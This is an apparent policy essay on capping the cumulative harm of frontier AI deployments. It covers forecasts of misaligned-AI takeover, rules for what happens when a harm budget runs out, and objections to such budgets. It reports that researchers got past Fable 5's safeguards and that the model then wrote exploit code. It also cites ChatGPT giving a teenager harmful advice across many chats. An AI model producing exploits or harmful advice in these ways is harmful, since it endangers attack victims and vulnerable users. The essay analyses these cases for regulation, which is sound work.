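Abaluck proposes testing the forecasters on related events that happen more often, such as release dates, the benchmark results of unreleased models, security incidents short of disaster, and signs that a model can copy itself. This would expose careless or overconfident forecasters, but it would not show whether any forecaster understands the last steps from a security incident to a takeover. As with the growth of microbes on Mars, there are no past cases to check those forecasts against.

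Current estimates differ widely. The AI Futures Project's is 75%, while Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. These figures cover different events and periods, so part of the gap may not be real disagreement, but a regulator would still have to pick one. Full-speed development would use about half of a 10% budget if it carries a 5% risk, and 13 times the budget if it carries a 75% risk.

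Averaging the assessors' estimates doesn't solve this, because one high estimate can determine the result. Suppose three assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.2% and 2.4%. The average is 0.9%, and a 10% budget lasts about a year. If the company persuades the third assessor to lower the estimate to 1.2%, the average falls to 0.5% and the budget lasts 21 months, even though the company is no safer. Assessors also have little existing practice to build on. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's review of risks at several AI companies, one of the closest existing examples, contains no numerical estimates of risk.

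So nobody can currently estimate these probabilities well enough for a regulator to promise the public that the total risk is below 10%. The estimates could still help compare plans, as long as the same assessors judge all of them by the same method. For example, the ranking of Gan's plans stays the same if the risk at full speed is lower than 75%, provided that every hazard falls in the same proportion.

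A regulator could therefore set the budget as a share of the full-speed hazard, such as one-tenth. Assessors who disagreed about the level of risk might still agree on whether a plan met that standard. The public would still not know how much danger it had accepted, because the remaining chance of catastrophe would be 0.5% if full speed carries a 5% risk and 13% if it carries a 75% risk. The assessors would also have to agree on how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, and Gan says nobody knows that.

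## What happens when the budget is spent

A harm budget limits harm only if something changes when it reaches zero. For an AI model, that change could be anything from freezing new features to withdrawing the model completely.

### From a freeze to full withdrawal

The invented chatbot, which causes 100 serious harms a month, uses up its yearly budget of 1,000 at the end of October. If the operator did nothing, it would cause 200 more by the end of the year. The table compares five rules for responding, under the assumptions that 60% of the harms come from medical questions, that the operator can block all of those questions, and that an older model causes 70 harms a month.

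| Exhaustion rule | Harms in November and December | Benefit lost | Can the operator reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze new features | 200 | Improvements to the product | Easily |
| Block medical questions | 80 | Good medical advice | Easily |
| Halve the number of users | 100 | All use by the people excluded | Yes, in stages |
| Return to the older model | 140 | The newer model's abilities | Yes |
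| Withdraw the chatbot | 0 | Everything | Yes, but some customers may not return |

A freeze on changes works for Google because changes cause most outages. The chatbot harms people through ordinary use, so a freeze only keeps new features from adding to the harm.

If a few uses cause most of the harm, blocking them is the best of the milder rules. Halving the number of users at random only halves the harm. Removing the riskiest users would reduce it more, but the operator has to know who they are. Limiting access at launch is easier than taking a product away from people who already use it. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at launch, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

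Returning to an older model helps only if the new one is more harmful. The older model may have weaker safeguards, and the developer can return to it only if they have kept it ready to run.

Only full withdrawal keeps the year's total at 1,000. It also ends a billion conversations a month, nearly all of them harmless, so a regulator would be reluctant to order it.

### Acting before zero

Milder rules can keep the total within the budget if they start earlier.

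| Budget already used | Date | Cut in harm needed to last the year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | End of May | 29% |
| 75% | Mid-August | 44% |
| 90% | End of September | 67% |
| 100% | End of October | 100% |

Blocking medical questions, which removes 60% of the harm, would be enough if the operator started by about September 20. This is a strong argument for a graded response, in which each step is fixed in advance and starts once a set amount of the budget has been used. The steps should also depend on the burn rate, since a single faulty update could use up the whole budget before the milder measures had any effect.

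### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The order tested whether a developer can stop a frontier model quickly, although it did not follow from a harm budget.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9. The same day, it gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

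Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A developer can therefore withdraw a model from its own servers quickly. Blocking only some users takes preparation, because the developer needs a reliable way to identify them.

The two sides disagree about how much harm the withdrawal prevented. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the withdrawal prevented little harm, since an attacker could have used one of those models instead.

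On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request it blocks. The settlement combined a restriction on risky uses with a partial return to an older model, and customers kept most of what the new model offered.

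Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that its other models stayed available, so the suspension disrupted them less than most withdrawals would. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year would be much more disruptive. Anthropic complied with the order while disputing it, and later promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

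Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Developers would match their response to the score. The score could help determine how much of a harm budget a jailbreak uses, but it would not limit the total harm from many minor jailbreaks.

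### Waymo leaves the freeways

In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed a narrower restriction, barring Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and one had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety," according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

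The DMV also reached this decision without a budget. It acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said these incidents involved no injuries or collisions. If so, they would have used none of a budget that counted only injuries, but might have exhausted one that also counted near misses.

Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covered only California. The California halt was the company's second there in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Riders lost freeway routes to airports but could still travel on city streets, where Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Freeway rides had been available in only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas.

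The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). But it also covers Waymo's permit for driverless testing, as *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports, so the company has to prove its fix without driverless runs on the state's freeways. The order against Anthropic created a similar difficulty because, as Rozenshtein warns, cutting off foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the model. A rule that restricts a service once its harm budget is spent should exempt the work needed to resume the service, as long as that work does not endanger outsiders.

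### Models that nobody can recall

None of these exhaustion rules can stop a model once its developer has published the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall such a model. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that the approach that satisfied the government about Fable 5 will never work for open models. Anthropic's filter runs on Anthropic's servers, and someone with their own copy of a model can leave the filter out.

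The developer can still stop publishing new versions, and websites can remove the download. Those steps reduce the number of new copies but do not affect existing ones. In the earlier example, copies of a model cause 100 harms in the first year and 333 in total. If the developer deducts harms only as they happen and the budget runs out after one year, another 233 harms will follow. The exhaustion rule therefore has to apply before publication, and the developer should publish only if the remaining budget covers all 333.

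### How a budget refills

A budget that never refilled would eventually end any deployment that caused even a little harm. Some form of renewal is therefore reasonable for ordinary harms.

The simplest budget covers a fixed period, such as a calendar year. But with a budget of 1,000 harms a year, a company could cause 1,000 in December and 1,000 more in January without exceeding either year's budget. A shorter period makes the total easier to exceed, as Apple's daily privacy reset did. A rolling window like Google's prevents the doubling by limiting the total over any 12 months to 1,000. But if one bad week uses up the whole allowance, the service stays closed for almost a year and then gets the full allowance back within a week.

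Neither method depends on whether the company has fixed the cause. Fable 5's return did, and Waymo's return to the freeways does. But a repair alone is not enough for a budget, because a company could cause 1,000 harms, fix the fault, and then cause 1,000 more through a different one. After a budget runs out, the regulator should therefore require both a new allowance and evidence of a repair.

Developers might also want to earn credit for safety work. If a new filter cuts the chatbot's harms from 100 to 50 a month, the remaining budget already lasts twice as long. A credit of 50 a month would reward the same improvement twice and bring the permitted harm back to 100. A refund makes more sense when the original deduction was too high. If a cautious forecast deducted 300 harms at release and reliable evidence later showed the true figure was 100, the regulator should return the other 200.

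A developer could also ask for credit for reducing harm elsewhere, for example by giving a safety tool to its competitors. The regulator would then have to estimate what the competitors would have done without it. The people the tool protects may also differ from those harmed under the extra allowance.

The easiest way to refill a budget is to raise the limit, and operators have the most reason to ask for this when they are about to reach the current one. The turtle cap came under pressure to be raised while Hawaii's swordfish boats were in port. A higher limit may still be justified, for instance if a product's benefits have grown. A regulator could allow for this by reviewing the limit on a set date each year and applying any increase only from the next period.

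A budget for catastrophic risk needs stricter treatment, because every renewal permits more risk of the same irreversible event. If a budget allows a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and is fully used for 30 years, the cumulative chance is 26%.

### A total with no enforced stop

The carbon budget for 1.5 °C is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a given chance of keeping global warming below that level. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that, for a 50% chance, 500 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2020. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated that 170 billion tonnes would remain at the start of 2026. That is about four years of emissions at the 2025 rate, so roughly 130 billion tonnes would be left at the end of 2026.

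Scientists' estimate of how much the world could still emit fell by 330 billion tonnes, but emissions account for only about 250 billion of that. The rest came from scientists revising the estimate itself. A harm budget for AI could shrink in the same way if researchers found that AI's harms were worse than they had thought.

The carbon budget has no rule for what happens when it is spent. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target, and the committee that oversees compliance has to be "non-punitive." Scientists have carefully measured and widely publicized the total for years, but fossil-fuel emissions reached a record in 2025. Governments can plan to exceed the budget and remove carbon dioxide from the air later, though this is expensive and uncertain, whereas a company that has exceeded a budget of deaths cannot reverse any of them.

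### Behavior near the limit

If the budget resets on a fixed date, companies have a reason to use up what is left. A developer with 300 harms left in December gains nothing by saving them, so it might launch a risky product that it would otherwise have tested for another month. Letting companies carry over unused allowance removes this incentive, but they could then save up several years' worth and use it all at once. The regulator could cap the carry-over at, say, a quarter of a year's budget.

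Operators also gain more from hiding harms as the remaining budget nears zero. Hiding one harm would delay the chatbot's shutdown by only about seven hours, but hiding one in six would make the budget last the whole year. With a budget of two serious incidents a year, hiding a single one could keep a product on the market for months. Budgets for rare and serious incidents therefore need the most independent checking.

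A company that has nearly used up its budget may also gamble. Suppose the chatbot has 20 harms left at the start of December and, at its usual rate, will have to close in about six days. The operator could instead release an untested update with a 60% chance of removing nearly all the harm and a 40% chance of causing 500 harms before anyone can stop it. The update would cause 200 harms on average, ten times the 20 caused by running as usual and closing on time. But the worst outcome for the company is closure until January in either case, and the update gives it a 60% chance of staying open.

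A simple remedy is to keep counting below zero and deduct any excess from the next allowance. If the gamble failed, the company would exceed its budget by 480 harms and start the new year with 520 instead of 1,000. The same rule gives a company reason to remain careful after its budget has run out. It cannot deter a gamble that risks catastrophe, because nobody may be left to enforce the deduction, so a risk budget has to block that gamble beforehand.

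### Users who move to a rival

Shutting down a chatbot can increase total harm if its users switch to a more dangerous one. If half of its conversations move to a rival that causes twice as much harm per conversation, total harm stays the same. If the rival is three times as harmful, the shutdown increases harm by 50%.

The Waymo ban could have a similar effect. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers, according to Sataua. If that held on freeways, riders who switched to human drivers would have injury crashes at more than five times the rate. However, the analysis covers all of Waymo's driving, and an average can hide a particular danger to people working in construction zones.

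There is less evidence about users of AI models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that shares in the Chinese developer Knowledge Atlas rose by over 30% on the Monday after the withdrawal, the day the company released a new open model. The week's four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models, were also Chinese. But most of that week came before the order, so the ranking does not show that people switched because of the order.

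Customers have reasons to consider switching. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that every unpredictable pause pushes developers and governments toward Chinese models. A published budget would make pauses more predictable, and a budget shared by all US developers would stop users from escaping it by switching between them. Neither would cover a foreign model that people can download.

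This is another argument for taking milder steps before the budget reaches zero. A user whose request goes to an older model, or who loses one risky feature, has less reason to leave than a user who loses the whole service.

### Who can order the stop

The developer has to be able to stop its own model, because nobody else can do so within hours. But it loses revenue while the model is off, so it should not decide whether the budget has run out or when service may resume. An independent regulator needs the legal power to make both decisions.

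California's DMV had this power over Waymo. It had issued the company's permits, so it could change them to exclude freeways without restricting the rest of the service. The Commerce Department had no equivalent permit for Anthropic's models. Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely used export rules, which the government had never applied to control access to an AI model. It is unclear whether letting a foreigner use a model on an American server counts as an export, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also questions whether the rules fit.

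The order stated no standard, which was a more serious problem than its legal basis. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set clear standards and a defined process. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

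The administration reportedly finalized its federal framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but has not published it, so developers and the public cannot use it to see a stop coming. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that the government publish which capabilities bring a model under the framework, what evidence it requires and how officials decide. To give developers and the public enough warning, a regulator with a harm budget would also have to publish the limit, the charges against it and the remaining balance.

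The same rules should apply to every developer, so that the regulator cannot single one out. Developers should also be able to appeal to a court, but the stop should stay in force until the court decides. If the chatbot kept running during a six-month appeal, it would cause another 600 serious harms. But a developer stopped by mistake would lose six months of revenue, so the court would need a short deadline.

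## The argument for harm budgets and the objections to it

The case for giving frontier AI deployment a harm budget rests on four premises:

1. Deployments that are each tolerable can be intolerable in total.
2. Limits on one model at a time do not restrict the total.
3. Developers gain from continuing while other people bear much of the harm, so someone has to fix a limit beforehand.
4. Regulators can measure the total well enough to act on it.

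If all four hold, frontier AI deployment should have a harm budget. Each has exceptions, and some of them are large.

### Tolerable alone, intolerable together

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that continually adding minor risks could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. Harm can also build up for a single user. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over several months, ChatGPT had given the teenager harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate chats, a pattern that a review of any single chat could have missed.

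One objection is that if every deployment does more good than harm, all of them together do too. This is true when benefits and harms simply add up, as with small thefts from unconnected people, but not when harms strain something everyone shares. Suppose a country's emergency teams can keep hospitals running through 50 cyberattacks a year. If seven AI services each lead to eight attacks, there will be 56, and patients may die in the last six, though no service would have caused a death by itself. Benefits can also overlap, since a seventh chatbot mostly does what the other six already do.

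AI companies also object that another dangerous model adds little risk if an equally dangerous one is already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is true. For misuse, it is true only if criminals know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. For accidents such as bad medical advice, harm grows with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the harm. The objection therefore applies mainly to some kinds of misuse.

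### Limits on one model at a time

None of the main company frameworks keeps a running total of harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they mostly accept or reject risks one by one, and often state no criteria for the combined risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on whether outsiders could verify how much risk the company tolerates.

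A defender of these frameworks could say they only need better limits. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* suggests, for example, that companies make clear whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already on the market. Always comparing with a world without modern AI would stop the standard from drifting. But if the limit for each chatbot were 40 added deaths a year compared with that world, ten chatbots that each added 30 would all pass, and together they would add 300.

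The regulator could decide that ten chatbots may cause 40 deaths in total and lower the limit to four deaths per chatbot. This would be a harm budget with equal shares, because the regulator would have chosen a total and would need to count the chatbots. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) similarly proposes treating a single company's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among capabilities. A company that wants to concentrate on coding, for example, could give it a larger share.

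A budget counted in cumulative hazard also makes it harder for each company to disclaim its part of a shared risk. An example in the comments on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* has three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The combined chance of disaster is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it by only 3.2 percentage points. In cumulative hazard, each developer contributes 1.61, a third of the total of 4.83.

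### Why fix the limit beforehand?

Williams and colleagues trace how companies have loosened their own rules as competition grew. Anthropic's 2023 policy let it relax its restrictions in response to a reckless rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024, the company extended the exception to any rival that passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such exception in their first frameworks but added one in 2025. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also take into account the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

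Developers have some incentive to limit harm because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. This incentive is stronger for protecting their own users than for protecting strangers whom criminals defraud with a model's help.

A more serious gap in the premise is that a conflict of interest is a reason for someone other than the developer to set the limit, but not a reason to set it in advance. An independent regulator could judge each release on the latest evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds, but this is also compatible with judging case by case.

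The best reason to fix a harm budget in advance is that regulators face pressure too, especially when a popular product is about to be halted. The economist Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), describes a similar tradeoff for pollution. An agency that can adjust a tax is more flexible than a legislature that fixes a total, but it is also more likely to give in to special interests. Fixing an AI harm budget in advance gives up some flexibility for protection against that influence, which is more worthwhile when the regulator is less independent.

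### Can anyone measure the total?

Undetected harm, disputed causes and missing failure records all count against the fourth premise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates and expert advice to estimate how often a harm occurs without language models. It then estimates how much the models add to that baseline, but no such baseline exists for loss of control over AI.

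Part of the reply is that the alternatives need the same information. Weitzman observes that choosing the right tax is as hard as choosing the right quantity. A regulator that cannot estimate the harm from a chatbot cannot tax that harm correctly or weigh it against the benefits either.

Rules that require specific equipment avoid this problem. Weitzman gives the example of an open-pit mine, where nobody can record how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. For AI harms that nobody can count, a regulator may do better to require particular safeguards. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for confirmed injuries, thefts and privacy breaches if someone independent searches for them, but it is false at present for a catastrophe without precedent.

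### The sunk-risk objection

Another objection, which would apply even if every measurement were perfect, is that a risk someone has survived does no harm, so it should not restrict what they do next.

*Mildly against COVID risk budgets* (2021) explains this with an example. During the pandemic, many people counted their risk in microCOVIDs, each a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, and allowed themselves perhaps 200 a week. The author wants to go to a party that would use 200. They estimate that going would shorten their life expectancy by about an hour, and they would happily spend an hour driving there. But a visit to a coffee shop earlier that day has already used 150, so the party would exceed the budget, even though the visit has made the party no less enjoyable and no more dangerous.

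The same dispute arose on the forum LessWrong under the post *Risk Contracts*, which proposes tradable allowances for the risk of destroying the world. In one version, the holder starts with an allowance of 5 in a trillion and subtracts the estimated risk of each action. The holder may transfer part of the allowance after deducting the chance that the recipient will break the rules, and anyone who builds an intelligent machine must give it a share.

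These allowances never refill, so safety takes more work with each generation of AI. Suppose one unit of work halves the risk from a new AI, and each AI passes half its allowance to its successor. If the first generation needs one unit of work, the tenth needs ten, and all ten together need 55.

A commenter objected that a person's allowance should refill. Driving to a movie on Friday might carry a 1-in-10-million risk of death, but someone who is alive on Saturday has lost nothing and again has a whole future to risk.

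### Seven pulls of the trigger

The critic's second example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, spun before every pull. Each pull has a one-in-six chance of death. If a player subtracts these probabilities from a budget of 1, seven pulls use up 7/6, which exceeds certain death. The true chance of dying is 1 − (5/6)^7, or 72%. The amount deducted also depends on how the player describes the game, because seven pulls use up 7/6 of the budget if counted separately but 72% if counted as a single event.

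The post's author replied, correctly, that the difference is negligible for small probabilities. Using cumulative hazard, H = −ln(1 − p), removes it for large ones too. Each pull has an H of −ln(5/6), or 0.182. Seven pulls add up to 1.276, which converts back to a probability of 1 − e^(−1.276), or 72%. The result is the same whether the player counts the pulls as one event or seven.

This corrects the arithmetic but doesn't answer the objection. Suppose the player has a budget of H = 1.1, which allows a 67% chance of death. Six pulls use 1.094, so a seventh would exceed the budget. Yet a player who has survived six pulls has the same one-in-six chance of dying on the next as on the first. If the prize was worth that risk before, and the player wants it just as much now, it is still worth it. A player who has won six prizes might reasonably want a seventh less, but that reason for stopping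 depends on the money won rather than the risk already taken.

The total risk still matters to someone deciding whether to start a seven-pull game. The objection is only that it should not constrain someone who has survived the pulls so far. A single person who judged every pull correctly would never need a budget.

### When past risk should still count

AI developers are not in that person's position. They may exaggerate the benefits of each new release, much as the COVID essay concedes in a footnote that a person might not trust their own judgment about parties. A fixed line then limits the risk from bad judgment. This is a good argument for commitment, but it addresses only overstated benefits. A company that believes a 1% risk is 0.1% will deduct too little and can make ten times as many releases before its budget runs out.

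According to the essay, budgets are useful mainly because they save people from having to negotiate. The author and a partner agree that whoever takes on 300 microCOVIDs of risk does the dishes one extra time. A housemate who hates such discussions instead lets everyone assume a weekly risk of 200 microCOVIDs and promises to warn them before exceeding it. The public is more like the housemate, because hospitals and banks cannot bargain over every AI release but could prepare for a published maximum.

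*Risk Contracts* gives another reply, which is that many people act independently. Each might accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of destroying the world for an enormous personal gain. If 1,000 people did, the chance of disaster would be 63%. The paper suggests giving everyone alive in 2016 an allowance of 10^(−15), for a total of about 7 in a million. This is a strong argument for limiting the sum of everyone's risks from now on. It doesn't explain why anyone should deduct last year's risks, because a yearly ceiling on the whole group would also limit the sum for the coming year.

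Harm that has occurred, such as 300 deaths caused by a chatbot last year, is different from a risk that passed without causing harm. An opponent could still say that those deaths are in the past and should not affect the next decision. But past harm often makes further harm worse. For example, a second attack can do more damage if the first has exhausted a hospital's emergency staff. Past harm is also evidence that the product is dangerous.

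Some past risks are not over. Radiation that an astronaut absorbed ten years ago may still cause cancer, and copies of a published AI model may still help an attacker. The COVID essay allows that the coffee shop visit might have mattered if it had been a week earlier, because the author could have become infectious by the night of the party.

The sunk-risk objection is therefore weak against budgets that count injuries. It is a strong objection to deducting the catastrophe risk posed by a model that has since been withdrawn safely. In that case, the main reason left for the deduction is the need for commitment.

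### A fixed total or a fixed price?

Someone who agrees that total harm matters may still prefer to tax it. Weitzman shows that the two methods give the same result if the regulator knows all the costs and benefits. If the regulator is unsure what it costs to avoid harm, a fixed tax leaves the amount of harm uncertain, while a fixed total leaves the cost uncertain. In terms of harm, Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the tax is

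σ²(c − b) / (2c²).

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of avoiding one more harm, c is how fast that cost rises with each further harm avoided, and b is how much worse each additional harm is than the last. A budget is better when b is larger than c, that is, when damage rises faster than the cost of preventing it. (The formula assumes straight-line changes in both and leaves out practical matters such as enforcement.)

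Suppose a regulator aims for 500 harms a year because it expects that avoiding one more would cost $1 million, which is also what avoiding it would be worth. Each further harm costs $2,000 more to avoid than the last, and the regulator's cost estimate turns out to be $200,000 too high or too low. With a tax of $1 million per harm, the developer will cause 400 harms if the estimate was too high and 600 if it was too low, whereas with a budget of 500 it will cause 500 in both cases.

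| How much worse each harm is than the last | Fixed tax compared with a budget | Rising tax compared with a budget |
|---|---|---|
| No worse | $10 million better | $10 million better |
| $2,000 worse | Equal | $5 million better |
| $8,000 worse | $30 million worse | $2 million better |

Small thefts belong in the first row, since the thousandth theft of $100 is about as bad as the first. The attacks on hospitals belong in the last row, because they become much worse once emergency teams cannot cope. Weitzman's own example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would be efficient, but nobody would know how many planes would come, and too few would be a disaster.

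A fixed tax is also risky when the cost of avoiding further harm hardly rises as more harm is avoided. This is why a 10% error in the tax could more than double the harm in the earlier choice between open and gated release.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002) give the main reply to Weitzman in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*. They argue that a tax can follow the actual damage, rising as the total rises, as in the last column of the table. In the example's last row, the developer would then cause 480 or 520 harms, and society would do slightly better than with a budget. The argument is sound, but to set such a tax, a regulator needs to know how damage rises with the number of harms. If damage jumps at some point, the tax has to jump there too, and it will work much like a budget.

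Two results favor fixed totals when knowledge is poor. *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) finds that permits are better than taxes if nobody can assign probabilities to how fast the costs of cutting pollution rise. Gan cites a 2023 finding that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk, presumably because a company that thinks its model is safe expects to cause little harm.

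*Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer, 2003) suggests that, for catastrophes, having a strict policy matters far more than whether it is a limit or a tax. The paper simulated a climate in which damage rises steeply beyond 3 °C of warming, from 1.3% of world output at 3 °C to 45% at 6 °C. Limits on emissions did better than taxes, but never by more than 10%. One reason is that governments can limit emissions but not the temperature, and the link between the two is uncertain. If nobody knows where the steep rise begins, the case for a fixed limit weakens further. AI regulators would have both problems, since they could measure dangerous requests or computing power but not how close a takeover is.

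The same literature gives a reason to be cautious about tradable risk contracts. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quantities can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are poor substitutes for each other. Fewer privacy breaches do not make up for a higher risk of a biological attack, so a company should not be able to trade one allowance for the other.

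### Liability and judging each case

Courts can also make developers pay for harm after it happens. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, explains that a tax has to be based on expected harm and won't account for everything that affects it, whereas a court only has to assess the harm that occurred. But many of those responsible are never sued, so Shavell recommends using liability fully and adding a tax to make up the shortfall. If victims recover their losses in a quarter of cases, a developer pays on average $250,000 for every $1 million of harm, and the tax should add $750,000.

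Liability can handle some cases where several companies contribute to the same harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. But liability doesn't cap total harm, and a bankrupt company cannot pay for a catastrophe. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that taxes can also pay for regulators, which a budget does only if the government auctions the shares.

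The COVID essay favors weighing costs and benefits case by case. This is the most flexible method, and if harm were priced correctly, it would permit the same releases as a well-chosen budget. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety decisions with high uncertainty, because it does not deal well with harms that nobody can quantify. A budget has the same problem, but a developer's optimistic account of the benefits cannot increase the total harm it allows.

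### A license to cause harm

A budget of 300 deaths may sound like permission to cause 300. Suppose a developer has caused only 200 by December, then discovers that a cheap repair would prevent two deaths before the end of the year. The budget gives it no reason to make the repair.

Numbers can also create false confidence. A commenter on *Risk Contracts* warns that people who calculate a risk often take more of it because they trust their model, and cites Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that collapsed although its calculations showed little danger. The post's author replies that any calculation is better than making it taboo to discuss a risk of extinction above zero. Both have a point, but the commenter's is stronger for AI takeover, where the calculations have so little to support them.

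The objection shows that a budget should not be the only rule. Safety regulators in other industries require companies to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, even when it is already below the limit. Under that duty, the developer would have to make the December repair. A tax on each harm would have a similar effect. Victims should also be able to sue whether or not the budget has run out.

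### Harm to people is not a resource

The deeper moral objection is that a person's life does not belong to the developer or the regulator, so neither has any right to count it as part of an allowance. If 100 of the permitted deaths don't happen, those people are still alive, but nothing is left over to use elsewhere, as there would be with unspent money. The developer's restraint during the rest of the year also does nothing for someone who died in January.

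Defenders of budgets can reply that every large deployment already accepts some harm. A company that releases a chatbot to 100 million people knows that some of them will follow bad advice. Declining to set a limit on that harm doesn't reduce it, and leaves the people at risk with no figure to dispute. Environmental groups could challenge Hawaii's turtle cap in court because the government had written it down.

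This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the deployment but dislikes the number, but it does not justify the deployment itself. If it is wrong to put hospital patients at risk for a product they never use, announcing the risk does not make it right, and per-person limits answer only part of that complaint. The right allowance for some harms is zero. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* treats the worst risks as absolute, meaning that no benefit could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. A regulator that agrees should prohibit those risks before deciding how much of any other harm to allow.
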